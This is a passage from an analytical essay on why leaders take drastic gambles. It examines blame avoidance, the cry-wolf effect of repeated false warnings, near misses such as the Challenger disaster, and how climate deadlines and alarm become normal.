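Wars offer evidence from more countries. Goemans and Fey cite several statistical studies in which the outcome of a war affected how long leaders stayed in power, as the theory requires. But Giacomo Chiozza and Hein Goemans found in *Peace through Insecurity* (2003) that leaders at greater risk of losing office were less likely to start an international crisis. One possible reason is that a crisis could itself endanger their position.

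Even in finance, where the theory began, some evidence goes against it. In a 2019 paper, Itzhak Ben-David, Ajay Palvia and René Stulz found that distressed American banks generally reduced their risks.

Leaders may also continue a losing war because they expect conditions to change. In *Rebel tactics*, Bueno de Mesquita (2017) models rebel leaders who fight on longer than their short-term interests justify, because events might make it easier to attract supporters. They do this especially when military fortunes vary widely. A president might fight on for the same reason, so doing so is only weak evidence of gambling to keep office.

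### Fear of blame

Kent Weaver argued in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* (1986) that politicians often care more about avoiding blame than about winning credit, because voters are more sensitive to losses than to gains. Politicians may keep an unpopular choice off the agenda, pass it to someone else, or involve so many people that voters cannot single anyone out.

One calculation covers both this incentive and the incentive to gamble. Let s be the leader's chance of staying in office if the steady measure falls short, f the chance of surviving a failed gamble, and p the gamble's chance of success. A leader who cares only about office prefers the gamble if

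p + (1 − p) × f > s

In the example at the start of this section, s and f were both zero, so the leader would accept any gamble with some chance of success, even though citizens gain on average only if p is above 0.5. If voters instead see a shortfall under the existing policy as bad luck or the last government's fault, s might be 0.7. With f still at zero, the leader will then refuse any gamble with p below 0.7, including those with p between 0.5 and 0.7, which would benefit citizens on average.

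Delay raises s if the harm will appear only after the next election. A visible but cautious step, such as an inquiry or mild sanctions, can also raise s because it shows the leader acting. Delegation mainly raises f, since the leader can blame a general or an independent agency for the failure. If f is 0.5, a gamble with a 40 per cent chance of success gives the leader a 70 per cent chance of staying. Delegation can therefore make a leader more willing to gamble.

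Concern for reputation can also discourage leaders from experimenting. Cugnon de Sévricourt describes a 2004 model by Sumon Majumdar and Sharun Mukand in which low-ability leaders may avoid a new policy that is worth trying, or keep a bad one they should reverse. She cites a 2021 study of American governors by Bernecker and colleagues in support of this theory, while Langtry and colleagues instead emphasise the study's finding that governors with strong electoral support were less likely to try risky welfare reforms, which resembles their own result.

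Leaders should be most inclined to gamble when they will almost certainly lose office on their current course and the gamble could succeed before voters or rivals can remove them. Fear of blame should hold them back when they are fairly secure, or when the harm from waiting is slow and hard to trace to them. A leader who expects a quiet retirement after an ordinary defeat, but prison after a disaster, also has a strong reason not to gamble. That reason disappears if even an ordinary defeat would lead to prison.

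### What the records could show

A leader who says in a document that nothing else will work may be responding to the country's needs or to their own. Cases where the two differ would give better evidence of the motive. For example, advisers might offer a plan they think is better for the country on average, and the leader might reject it because its benefits would arrive after the election. A leader might also become willing to gamble after a fall in the polls, while forecasts of the underlying problem stayed the same.

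This comparison isn't possible in the Iranian case, because Carter's poll numbers and the negotiations worsened over the same months. Hamilton Jordan's hopes for the rescue show that people close to Carter were thinking about the election, but not that it determined the decision to attempt the rescue.

Officials who fear blame should behave differently. They might commission another review that would not change the decision whatever it found, or argue more about who will sign an order than about whether it will work. They might also postpone a choice until after an election even though they expect to learn nothing in the meantime.

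A change of leader provides another test. Sarah Croco argued in *The Decider's Dilemma* (2011) that the public punishes leaders for losing a war mainly when they share responsibility for starting it. A successor who doesn't share that responsibility can withdraw with less risk of punishment. If the successor has the same forecasts as the previous leader but ends the war, the previous leader may well have been fighting to keep office, though the two could also have disagreed about what the war was worth.

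## What repeated warnings do to belief and action

Voters and officials usually learn of a coming disaster from a warning, and most of them remember false alarms, which are warnings of events that then did not happen. Researchers call a weaker response after false alarms the cry-wolf effect, after Aesop's fable of a boy who falsely cries wolf so often that nobody comes when a wolf appears. Repeated warnings could lead to a high-variance measure in two ways. If people stop believing the warnings, a government may put off cheap precautions until only drastic ones are left. If people believe them more each time, they may accept a drastic measure before anything has gone wrong.

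### When a warning is worth heeding

Even a warning that is probably false can be worth heeding. Suppose that a precaution costs C and would prevent a loss of L, and that the event has probability P. Without the precaution, the average loss is P × L, so the precaution pays on average when

P > C / L

Bolton and Katok (2018), in *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, use this cost–loss rule as their standard for a good decision. By this rule, a town should spend £1 million on an evacuation that would prevent £50 million of harm if the chance of a flood is above 2 per cent. The rule compares averages, so a risk-averse town might evacuate at a lower probability.

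Bayes' rule gives the probability of the event after a warning. For illustration, suppose that 1 per cent of storms cause a flood. A forecaster warns of 90 per cent of the floods, but also issues a warning before 9 per cent of the harmless storms. Then

probability of a flood after a warning = (0.01 × 0.9) / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.09) ≈ 0.092

Over 10,000 storms, the forecaster would issue 981 warnings, and floods would follow 90 of them. More than nine in ten warnings would be false alarms, yet the town should heed them all if protection costs less than about 9 per cent of the loss. If a flood costs 100 points and protection costs 5, heeding every warning costs 5,905 points, including 1,000 for the ten floods that came without a warning. Ignoring every warning costs 10,000. If protection costs 12 points, heeding every warning costs 12,772, so the town would do better to ignore them.

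Most of this forecaster's warnings are false because floods are rare, not because the forecaster is careless. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014) explain in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* that even an alarm system that catches most events and rarely goes off when there is no event can produce mostly false alarms if the event is rare. If 10 per cent of storms caused floods, 53 per cent of the same forecaster's warnings would be correct. Weather agencies often report the false alarm ratio, the share of warnings with no event. In the original example it is 91 per cent, although the forecaster issues warnings for only 9 per cent of harmless storms.

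People may have good reason to respond differently to the same warning. A comment in *How much should the ideal person cry wolf*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, describes a shepherd for whom a wolf would be 100 times as bad as giving a warning. For his neighbours, a wolf would be only 10 times as bad as having to come running. If a wolf follows 9 per cent of his warnings, he is right to give them and the neighbours are right to stay at home. Governments face a similar problem when the people who would bear the burden of a precaution are not the ones the disaster would hit.

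### Wrong warnings and unlikely events

On 13 January 2018, an emergency alert told people across Hawaii that a missile was on its way, but nobody had fired one and the warning was wrong. A warning of a 5 per cent chance is different, because it implies that probably nothing will happen. Brenda Mackie's briefing note *False Alarms and Near Misses* compares a properly constructed warning to fire insurance, which is not a mistake just because the house never burns. *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf* (Woods, 2022) applies the point to pandemics, nuclear war and AI. In the parable, villagers treat a boy's repeated warnings of a 5 per cent chance as predictions that a wolf will come, dismiss him as an alarmist when none does, and abandon their precautions before one arrives.

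The villagers should take the boy's record into account, but it doesn't tell them much. Suppose that he gives ten warnings about ten independent nights. If the chance of a wolf really is 5 per cent each night, all ten will pass quietly with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent. If a rival is right that the chance is only 1 per cent, the probability of ten quiet nights is about 90 per cent. For a villager who at first thought the two estimates equally likely to be right, the probability that the boy is right becomes

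(0.5 × 0.599) / (0.5 × 0.599 + 0.5 × 0.904) ≈ 0.40

The ten quiet nights therefore lower the probability that the boy is right only from 50 per cent to about 40. The villager's estimate of the chance of a wolf the next night, a weighted average of the two figures, falls from 3 per cent to 2.6. It would take 54 quiet nights to bring the probability that the boy is right below 10 per cent. A wolf on the eleventh night would raise it to 77 per cent.

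A warning that gives a higher probability is easier to refute. If the boy had given a 50 per cent chance each time, and had been right about the odds, the probability of ten quiet nights would have been about one in a thousand, so the villagers could have dismissed him. A warning without a number, such as "a wolf could come", is compatible with almost any record. Several warnings about the same event can be tested only once. If ten people warn of a 5 per cent chance of a wolf on the same night and no wolf comes, a villager who thought there was a 50 per cent chance that they were right should lower that only to about 49 per cent.

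### False alarms in the laboratory

*Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (LeClerc, 2014) reviews evidence that events seem less likely to people who learn the odds from repeated experience than to people who read a description of those odds. Someone who has sat through many storm warnings may therefore underestimate a danger they would take seriously if they had only read about the odds.

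*The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) reports an experiment on the effect of false alarms. In each round, participants saw a forecast of the overnight low and advice from a decision aid, then chose whether to salt an imaginary town's roads or risk ice. The Society for Risk Analysis, in *Bad weather warnings most effective if probability included, new research suggests*, called the result the first evidence that false alarms contribute to people ignoring weather warnings. But *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) cites the same experiment as evidence against the effect, because lowering the false alarm ratio did not significantly change how often participants followed the advice. Both descriptions could be right if only large differences in the ratio matter.

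Bolton and Katok compared two ways of wording a forecast. In their main experiment, 240 students each played 100 rounds of a game in which they could pay for protection or risk losing 100 points. The chance of a loss varied from round to round and averaged 50 per cent. Some students saw the probability for each round, some saw only a recommendation, some saw both and some saw neither. The table gives the results for students who had to pay 75 points for protection. Their best choice was to buy it only when the chance of a loss was above 75 per cent.

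| Forecast | Paid when the chance of a loss justified it | Took the risk when that was the better choice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 77% |
| Recommendation only | 62% | 86% |
| Probability only | 88% | 81% |
| Both | 82% | 83% |

Recommendations worked well when they told students to do what they would probably have done anyway, but they were much less effective than probabilities at getting students to pay for protection. The pattern was similar when protection cost only 25 points, which made paying the sensible default and advice to take the risk unusual.

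False alarms explain part of the difference. At the same stage of the game, each additional wrong forecast lowered the odds that a student would follow unusual advice. Bolton and Katok's coefficients imply a drop of about 5 per cent for students who saw probabilities and about 9 per cent for those who saw only recommendations. Past errors did not make students less likely to follow advice that matched the default. Bolton and Katok suggest that people who lose faith in a forecast go back to what they would have done without one. In a second study, explaining how the computer derived its recommendations was a poor substitute for showing the probabilities.

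This is good evidence that a false alarm does less damage when the warning was explicitly uncertain. It is weaker evidence about disasters, because losses in the game were frequent and small, and the students saw the result of every round within seconds.

### When people can check

Manzey and colleagues ran four experiments with 256 participants, in which an alarm system helped with one of several tasks. The share of alarms that were correct ranged from 10 to 90 per cent. In the first experiment, participants could not check the alarms. When half or fewer of the alarms were correct, most participants left many of them unanswered.

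A common response is probability matching, in which people act on about the same share of alarms as they believe to be correct. This is a poor strategy under the cost–loss rule, though it may feel like a reasonable compromise. In the flood example with protection at 5 points, a town that heeded 9 per cent of warnings at random would get only 9 per cent of the benefit of heeding them all.

The cry-wolf effect was much smaller when participants could compare an alarm with other data, even when checking took more effort. However, an additional task changed how participants responded.

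Air traffic controllers seem to cope with false alerts. In *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System* (2009), Christopher Wickens and colleagues examined 495 automatic alerts that two aircraft might come too close. About 45 per cent were false. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but there was no sign that they ignored true ones or responded more slowly. This may be because controllers can see the aircraft on their screens and often act before the alert sounds. A cabinet warned about a future epidemic cannot observe the threat so directly, though it can ask a second group of experts to check the evidence.

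### Tornado warnings

About three-quarters of tornado warnings in the United States are false alarms, and the share varies from place to place. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) examined tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. They found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a higher share of warnings were false alarms, after accounting for the strength and frequency of tornadoes and how early the warnings came. Casualty counts measure actual harm and, unlike survey answers, do not depend on people's memories. But Simmons and Sutter could not observe whether people had ignored the warnings, so some other difference between areas could explain the result.

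For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), Trainor, Nagele and colleagues interviewed 804 people by telephone about what they had done, usually within a month of a tornado or a tornado warning in their county. They compared the answers with each county's false alarm ratio over three years. Their coefficients imply that where the ratio was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that someone had taken any protective action were about 18 per cent lower, and the odds of sheltering rather than doing nothing were about 39 per cent lower. They believed this was the first direct quantitative evidence of such a link, and urged significant caution in interpreting it. Only 11 per cent of the sampled phone numbers led to an interview, and older people were heavily overrepresented.

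Lim and colleagues found no such link in four online surveys of 4,162 people in twelve south-eastern states. The false alarm ratio in participants' counties averaged 87 to 88 per cent over five years, but neither this ratio nor the number of warnings predicted whether participants said they had acted on a past warning. The surveys were much larger than the telephone study, but they relied on memories of events that could have happened long before.

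Both studies also asked people how common they thought false alarms were, with very different results:

| Study | Where the actual ratio was higher | Where people thought false alarms were more common |
|---|---|---|
| Trainor and colleagues | Less protective action | No clear difference |
| Lim and colleagues | No clear difference | More protective action |

In Lim and colleagues' study, each additional percentage point in a person's estimate of the false alarm ratio raised the odds of having taken protective action by only about 0.8 per cent. Other researchers have found the opposite. Jauernic and van den Broeke, for example, reported in 2017 that people who thought false alarms were more common were less likely to seek shelter.

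### Why perceived and actual ratios give different results

Most people seem to have little idea how often tornado warnings are false. Participants in the online surveys estimated on average that 39 per cent were false, less than half the true figure, and their estimates were unrelated to the false-alarm records of their own counties. In the telephone study, 65 per cent rated the frequency of false alarms as 1 or 2 on a scale from 1 to 10, although more than half of the warnings were false in most areas.

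One reason is that the National Weather Service broadcasts its warnings but has no routine way of telling the public that a warning was false, or why. The counties in the online surveys had received only about 12 or 13 warnings each in five years, and few residents would have noticed them all.

People also disagree about what a false alarm is. When Trainor and colleagues asked for a definition, 41 per cent of respondents described an event that had not happened as predicted, which is close to the official meaning. Another 35 per cent described a warning issued without good reason, and some spoke of being lied to. About 7 per cent thought of a siren test or a malfunction, and 2 per cent denied that false alarms exist. So someone who considers every official warning justified may report few false alarms, even after a dozen harmless storms.

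The same person's answers may be inconsistent. On average, participants in the online surveys rated warnings as about 65 per cent accurate and put the false alarm ratio at 39 per cent, and these figures fit together fairly well. But people who gave higher false alarm ratios did not tend to give lower accuracy ratings. The answers therefore don't seem to reflect careful estimates of probability.

Worry about tornadoes might explain a link between perceived false alarms and action, regardless of any cry-wolf effect. Worried people probably notice more warnings, remember more false ones and are quicker to take shelter. People who perceived a higher share of false alarms would then act more, even if each false alarm slightly reduced their trust.

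The actual ratio avoids this problem but has others. It could affect people who never think about percentages, through their neighbours' habits or a general sense that nothing ever happens, but it could also reflect something else about the county. It is also imprecise because it is usually calculated from few warnings. If 87 per cent of a county's warnings are false in the long run, twelve warnings will all be false about 19 per cent of the time, which makes the county look worse than it is. Such errors could hide a real effect in the online surveys.

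People's predictions of how they would respond are even less reliable. After a false alarm, 58 per cent of Lim and colleagues' participants said they would be more likely to listen to future warnings and follow directions, while 38 per cent said they would second-guess them. Barnes (2006), in *Public Perceptions of Flash Flood False Alarms*, surveyed 419 people on flood plains in Denver. She found that 78 per cent wanted more warnings even if that meant more false alarms, and 77 per cent said one or two false alarms would not reduce their confidence. Barnes notes that people may not act as they say they would.

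The cry-wolf effect is well established in laboratory studies of repeated alarms. Outside the laboratory, the best evidence concerns tornadoes, where people have minutes to respond, and the studies disagree. False alarms may matter less when people have days to compare sources. In 1996, South Carolina ordered evacuations for two hurricanes that came ashore in North Carolina instead. According to Barnes's account of work by Dow and Cutter, residents did not seem less willing to evacuate in future, and treated official orders as only one of several things to consider.

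### The cost of giving a warning

False alarms can also affect the people who give warnings. Caviola, Coleman and colleagues (2024), in *Crying wolf*, ran ten studies with 5,342 participants and found that people were reluctant to warn of unlikely disasters because they feared blame if nothing happened. In one study, 397 Americans imagined being experts who saw a 5 per cent chance of a deadly new virus. They could recommend spending $10 billion on a vaccine, but the money would be wasted if the virus never appeared. On a scale from 1 to 7, their willingness to warn averaged 5.25 if they could remain anonymous and 4.56 if they could not.

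People were more afraid to warn of unlikely events, even when the expected harm was the same. In one study, participants imagined a storm with either a 1 per cent chance of killing 100 million people or a 99 per cent chance of killing one million. They were more willing to give up a quarter of a month's income to stay anonymous when warning of the unlikely storm. Elected local policymakers in the United States also had a stronger preference for anonymity when warning of an unlikely, severe loss of revenue than of a likely, smaller one.

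The fear of being blamed for a false alarm has some basis. Caviola and colleagues found that even judges and lawyers considered a warning less justified if the event had not happened, although the warner had the same information in both cases. Warners were blamed less if they had stated how unlikely the event was, which fits Bolton and Katok's finding that false alarms are less damaging when warnings include probabilities.

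All of these warnings were imaginary, and the differences were modest. People's willingness to warn about the virus in public was still above the middle of the scale. Real experts may also gain attention or research funding from a warning. But if reluctance keeps some of them quiet, the absence of a warning is less reassuring than it seems. Suppose the forecaster in the flood example withholds half of all warnings at random. Each remaining warning is as reliable as before, but the chance of a flood when there is no warning rises from about 0.1 to 0.6 per cent.

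### From disbelief to delay

Reasonable people can come to doubt a warning and then delay acting on it. After ten quiet nights, the villager's estimate fell from 3 to 2.6 per cent, so a fence that costs 2.8 per cent of the expected damage from a wolf was worth building before those nights but not after them. If the boy was right about the 5 per cent, giving up the fence is a mistake, but a reasonable one. People are likely to make larger mistakes if they treat each quiet night as proof that the warning was wrong.

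The experiments support the claim that false alarms can weaken individuals' response. None tested whether governments respond the same way. Officials have staff who can check a warning, as the controllers do, so they might be less affected. But they also have budgets to defend, so they may welcome a reason to wait.

Officials might delay warnings even if the public is still listening. Mackie (2016), in *'Deaf Ears'*, writes that agencies may play down a threat or postpone a warning because they worry that people will tire of the message. Barnes cites a study in which emergency managers kept their confidence after false alarms but expected the public to lose it. If that expectation is wrong, believing in a cry-wolf effect could do more harm than the effect itself.

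Delay does not always remove the milder options, and a government that has run out of them may still refuse to gamble. None of the studies of false alarms followed a case from the first ignored warning to a drastic measure. People can also stop paying attention to a danger they still believe in, which would cause a similar delay without any loss of trust.

### From belief to acceptance

Repeated warnings can also make people more certain that a disaster is coming. Suppose three forecasters, each as accurate as the one in the flood example, make their errors independently and all warn of the same flood. The probability of a flood is 9 per cent after one warning, 50 per cent after two and 91 per cent after three. If the second and third forecasters are repeating the first, the probability stays at 9 per cent.

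Many people probably give too much weight to repetition. In 1977 the psychologists Lynn Hasher, David Goldstein and Thomas Toppino found that people rated statements as more likely to be true if they had seen them before. This may not apply to repeated warnings, because the study used general-knowledge statements, and people who hear a warning for years also see that nothing has happened.

Caviola and colleagues found that participants were more willing to warn if others had already done so, because they would share any blame. A sudden burst of warnings may therefore reflect a lower risk of blame rather than a greater danger. The warnings can still be informative if they reveal honest opinions that experts had kept to themselves.

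A drastic measure is easier to justify when people believe more strongly that a disaster is coming. Suppose the measure would cost 30 per cent as much as the disaster and has only a 40 per cent chance of preventing it. On average, it is worthwhile if the probability of the disaster is above 0.3/0.4, or 75 per cent. Someone should therefore accept it after hearing three independent warnings, but not after two.

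But the same belief justifies a cheap precaution much earlier. A reliable measure that costs 5 per cent of the loss is worth taking after a single warning, and once it is in place, the drastic measure would prevent little further loss. As belief accumulates, people should therefore turn to a high-variance measure only if they think the milder ones are inadequate, or if somebody has blocked them.

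Warnings can also change a leader's incentives without changing anyone's estimate of the danger. Once experts have warned in public, a leader will find it harder to blame a disaster on bad luck. In the earlier calculation, a leader with a 70 per cent chance of surviving a failure of the steady measure refused a gamble with a 40 per cent chance of success. If a public record of ignored warnings cut that chance of survival to 30 per cent, the same leader would accept the gamble.

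The arithmetic shows that belief could lower resistance to drastic measures, but none of the studies of warnings tested whether it does. They measured whether people salted roads, paid for protection or took shelter, which are ordinary precautions with fairly predictable results. An experiment could test the link by giving people a series of warnings and then a choice between a mild measure and one whose results could vary widely.

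Historical cases could help show which of the two paths led to a drastic measure. If it was disbelief and delay, support for precautions should have been weak or falling before the disaster, and the measure should have come after it. If it was accumulated belief, support for drastic action should have risen before the disaster, or without one. Researchers would need opinion surveys and official papers from the time of the warnings, because people who have lived through a disaster tend to remember having expected it, even if they did not.

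## How alarm becomes normal, with climate policy as the case

Normalisation of alarm means that people come to treat a state of warning as ordinary, even if they still believe the warning. This can happen because their attention to the danger fades, because they survive a near miss and conclude that they are safe, or because they begin to regard worse conditions as normal. Each of these makes it easier to carry on as before, which isn't always the cautious choice.

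### Attention that fades

House prices roughly show how much people think about floods, because buyers who have a flood in mind pay less for a house near a river. Bakkensen, Ding and Ma review several studies of this discount. Atreya, Ferreira and Kriesel found that houses on the flood plain in Dougherty County, Georgia, lost value after a flood in 1994, but the discount disappeared within four to six years. Bin and Landry found discounts of 6 to 20 per cent in Pitt County, North Carolina, after Hurricanes Fran and Floyd, which disappeared after five or six years.

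Part of this change may be a correction, because people can overreact just after a disaster. Suppose a house has a 1 per cent chance of flooding each year, and a flood would destroy 30 per cent of its value, so the average loss is 0.3 per cent of the value per year. For an uninsured buyer who discounts future losses at 5 per cent a year, this justifies a permanent price discount of 0.3/5, or 6 per cent. Buyers who first demanded a 20 per cent discount and later demanded none would go from overestimating the risk to ignoring it, and they could do so without learning anything new about the river.

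### Near misses

A near miss is an event that could easily have ended in disaster but by luck did not. Unlike in a false alarm, the hazard actually occurs. PreventionWeb gives the example of a house that survives a mudslide because of where the trees happen to stand.

In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008), students and NASA employees and contractors rated a project manager whose mission had succeeded, failed or escaped failure by luck. They gave the lucky and successful managers similar ratings, and the manager who failed a clearly different one. In further experiments, people who knew about earlier near misses made riskier choices than people who did not. They felt safer, though they had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure. *Why Near-Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes*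 (Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin, 2011) makes a similar argument about how people prepare for storms.

The effect depends on how people interpret the event. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, found that people took more risks if they thought of a near miss as a disaster that did not happen, but more precautions if they saw it as one that almost happened. The pattern held for decisions about hurricane evacuation, Caribbean cruises and deep-water drilling. Most of this evidence comes from imagined situations. Bakkensen and colleagues describe one case in which house buyers, who had real money at stake, seem to have reacted with more alarm. After a disaster narrowly missed a county, house prices in its flood zones fell by 19 per cent relative to other houses there.

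A near miss is partly good news, but it can still be a reason to raise an estimate of risk. Suppose a town puts the chance of a severe storm at 5 per cent a year and the chance that such a storm would flood the town at 40 per cent, which makes the yearly chance of a flood 2 per cent. A severe storm then arrives and the town stays dry. The town may reasonably conclude that severe storms are more common than it thought, say 8 per cent a year, but that they cause a flood only 35 per cent of the time. Its estimate for a flood should then rise to 2.8 per cent. People who notice only that the town stayed dry would lower the 40 per cent to 35 but leave the 5 per cent unchanged, and conclude that the yearly chance of a flood had fallen to 1.75 per cent.

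The best-known example of an organisation that got used to near misses is NASA before the *Challenger* disaster. The space shuttle broke apart shortly after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Rubber seals called O-rings kept hot gas inside the joints of its booster rockets. In Retro Report's *Lessons from the Challenger Tragedy*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan explains that when a seal was first damaged, NASA ran tests and thought it had found the cause. The next launch went well, but the damage recurred a few launches later. Each time, a second seal held the gas in, so NASA waived its requirements for the seals instead of stopping flights to redesign the joint. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, engineers also added a heat-resistant putty, and NASA came to see the problem as an acceptable risk because the shuttle kept returning.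 Before *Challenger*'s last flight, engineers warned about the cold but did not have enough data to persuade managers to wait.

Vaughan calls this the normalization of deviance, meaning that departures from a safety rule become routine in an organisation. This did not require anyone to stop believing that gas leaks were dangerous. Many parts behaved unexpectedly on every mission, so damage to a seal did not stand out. In this case the habit led to more risk-taking, because carrying on as before was risky.

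Leaders can partly resist the habit. BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* reports Madsen's finding that NASA recorded near misses better, and learned more from them, when its leaders emphasised safety and the importance of the project. Staff were reporting few near misses when the shuttle *Columbia* launched on the 2003 flight in which it was lost.

### When worse conditions become the reference point

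People may also stop seeing their situation as a loss. In the running example, a crisis lowers the government's position from 60 points to 40. Suppose it can now adopt a measure with an even chance of leading to 60 points or 20, which is still 40 on average. With the value formulas from prospect theory, and leaving probability weights aside, a government that still regards 60 as normal compares

staying = −2.25 × 20^0.88 ≈ −31

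gamble = 0.5 × 0 − 0.5 × 2.25 × 40^0.88 ≈ −29

It accepts the gamble, which offers an even chance of losing nothing. Once it regards 40 as normal, the comparison becomes

staying = 0

gamble = 0.5 × 20^0.88 − 0.5 × 2.25 × 20^0.88 ≈ −9

and it refuses.

Under these formulas, the government turns against the gamble once its idea of normal has fallen to about 53 points, only a third of the way from 60 to 40. If that idea drifts down by 2 points a year, the government will favour the gamble for a little over three years after the crisis. If officials needed four years to prepare the measure, the government would no longer support it by the time they finished, even though the measure's odds and the baseline had not changed.

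A slow decline may never produce such a period. If conditions worsen by 2 points a year and people compare each year with the one before, they never feel a loss of more than 2 points. When conditions reach 40, the reference point is 42, so staying scores about −4 and the gamble about −11.

People seem to adjust quickly to unusual weather. In *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception of climate change* (2019), Frances Moore and colleagues analysed more than two billion Twitter posts from the United States. People posted less about unusual temperatures after these had recurred for a few years, and their idea of normal weather seemed to depend on the previous two to eight years. But the mood of their posts during such weather did not improve. This fits fading attention better than a complete change of reference point, which should also have reduced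 the sense of loss.

An explicit target may preserve an old reference point. *Missed It By 'That Much'* (2026) argues that firms that fall just short of a target take disproportionate risks, because their managers are frustrated and keep imagining how they could have reached it. A temperature limit in a treaty might affect governments similarly, but that is a guess.

### When the drastic option becomes familiar

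Drastic options can become familiar too, which may make people more willing to use them. Suppose the government in the example dislikes the drastic measure because it is strange, and this takes 5 points off the gamble's score. With 60 as the reference point, the gamble now scores about −34 and the government stays where it is. If the dislike shrinks to 1 point, the gamble scores −30 and the government accepts it. But once 40 points has become normal, the government rejects the gamble however familiar the measure is, because the gamble scores −9 even without any dislike. Familiarity therefore makes people more willing to gamble only if they get used to the drastic option before they get used to the loss.

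In the Iranian hostage crisis, the rescue force rehearsed for months while Carter, on McDermott's account, still compared his position with what it had been before the embassy fell. There is also some evidence that people are becoming more familiar with solar geoengineering, the reflection of sunlight to cool the Earth. *A new hope or phantom menace*, by Baum, Brutschin and colleagues, describes a 2018 study by Braun and colleagues that surveyed people twice. Negative feelings about the technology tended to weaken over time, and acceptance rose as those feelings weakened.

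Small trials could speed up this process. A trial that goes well provides evidence about what it tests, but little about harm that would appear only at full scale or after decades. Officials who conclude from a few uneventful trials that the whole measure is safe would be making the same mistake as the managers who kept launching the shuttle.

### The twelve-year deadline

Scientists and campaigners have often used deadlines to stop alarm about the climate from fading. *Why setting a climate deadline is dangerous* (Asayama, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019) explains the origin of the best-known one. In 1992 governments agreed to prevent "dangerous" interference with the climate. From the mid-1990s they increasingly took this to mean keeping warming below 2°C, and in 2015 the Paris Agreement introduced 1.5°C as an alternative limit. Peak temperature rises almost in proportion to total carbon dioxide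 emissions, so researchers could convert a temperature limit into a carbon budget, the amount the world can still emit without exceeding the limit. Dividing this budget by yearly emissions gives the time left. For instance, a budget of 400 units lasts ten years at 40 units a year and twenty years at 20.

In October 2018 the IPCC, the United Nations panel on climate science, concluded that warming would probably reach 1.5°C between 2030 and 2052 if it continued at the current rate. Newspapers turned the early end of this range, then 12 years away, into a deadline for avoiding catastrophe.

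In the threshold models, a deadline and a fixed limit favour gambles only if missing the limit by a little is almost as bad as missing it by a lot. Asayama and colleagues argue that climate change has no cliff edge of this kind, and that its effects are more likely to be intermittent, slow and gradual. If they are right, governments that miss the 1.5°C limit still have good reason to prefer 1.6°C to 1.8°C, and steady emissions cuts remain worthwhile after the deadline.

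Asayama and colleagues also expect politicians under pressure to extend the deadline rather than meet it. A government could redefine the limit so that temperatures may exceed it for a while if they later come back down, or use solar geoengineering to stay below the limit while emissions continue. They compare this to borrowing time, a debt that the world could repay only by removing large amounts of carbon dioxide from the air. They also worry that others will take over the language of emergency to justify solar geoengineering or more authoritarian government. Future Earth's *Can declaring a climate emergency have unintended consequences* similarly says that supporters of geoengineering could argue that emergencies call for desperate measures.

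The Cambridge geographer Mike Hulme, one of Asayama's co-authors, objects to the idea of a climate emergency. In October 2018, he rejected "cliff-edge deadline-ism" as bad psychology, bad science and ineffective politics in *Against climate emergency* (Hulme, 2018). He developed the argument a year later in *Climate Emergency Politics Is Dangerous*, published in Issues in Science and Technology. He argues that an emergency reduces policy to a single number, the date when net carbon emissions reach zero, and draws attention away from problems such as poverty and antimicrobial resistance. As an example of the danger, he cites the French carbon tax of 2018, which seemed well designed for a climate emergency but which President Emmanuel Macron had to abandon. Hulme also doubts that anyone could end a climate emergency, because only meeting carbon targets decades away would justify doing so. An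 emergency that lasts for decades seems very likely to become normal.

A professor of public affairs at the University of Wisconsin–Madison replied to Hulme in Issues in Science and Technology's *Climate Emergency Hazard*. The professor accepts that declaring an emergency is risky but argues that the narrow focus Hulme fears would not last, because recessions, wars and epidemics would keep interrupting it. The reply also argues that thirty years of treating the climate as one concern among many have brought little progress. Power stations and other carbon-intensive infrastructure last for decades, so another thirty years of the same approach would leave governments in 2050 with much worse choices, including deciding how much sunlight to block.

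Both sides therefore want to avoid a rushed decision about solar geoengineering. The critics think deadlines will make one more likely, and the defender thinks delay will. Neither side offers measurements of how deadlines affect policy. The disagreement is partly about timing, since alarm could speed up emissions cuts in its first few years and then encourage gambles once governments have missed the target.

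### What happens when a deadline passes

In 2017 Christiana Figueres, formerly the UN's chief climate official, and other prominent figures published an essay in *Nature* titled "Three years to safeguard our climate". They wrote that the Paris temperature goals would become "almost unattainable" if emissions kept rising or even stayed level after 2020, and they set targets for that year. Legal Planet's *The Danger of Climate Change Deadlines* (2020), by Jesse Reynolds, checked these as the three years ended:

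| Target for 2020 | Latest figure Reynolds found |
|---|---|
| At least 30% of electricity from renewable sources | 26.4% (2019) |
| Electric vehicles at least 15% of new car sales | 2.6% (2019) |
| Cities bring at least 3% of their buildings to near-zero emissions each year | Renovations of any kind below 1.5% (2019) |
| At least $1 trillion a year for climate action | $546 billion (2018) |
| More than $810 billion a year in green bonds | About $255 billion (2019) |

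Emissions did fall in 2020, but only because the pandemic slowed the world economy. Reynolds expected campaigners to respond by extending the deadline, and they have kept setting new ones. In April 2024 Simon Stiell, the UN's climate chief, gave a speech titled "Two years to save the world", a period that ended in April 2026. In October 2025 António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, said warming would now inevitably exceed 1.5°C, and called for temperatures to return to that level by the end of the century. Asayama and colleagues predicted this redefinition, though the new goal may also be the most useful one left.

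Reynolds also thinks that missed deadlines discourage supporters and give opponents an argument to use against them. This is plausible, but he offers it as opinion, without measurements. A good test would compare the same people's trust in climate science and support for emissions cuts before and after a deadline they had heard of.

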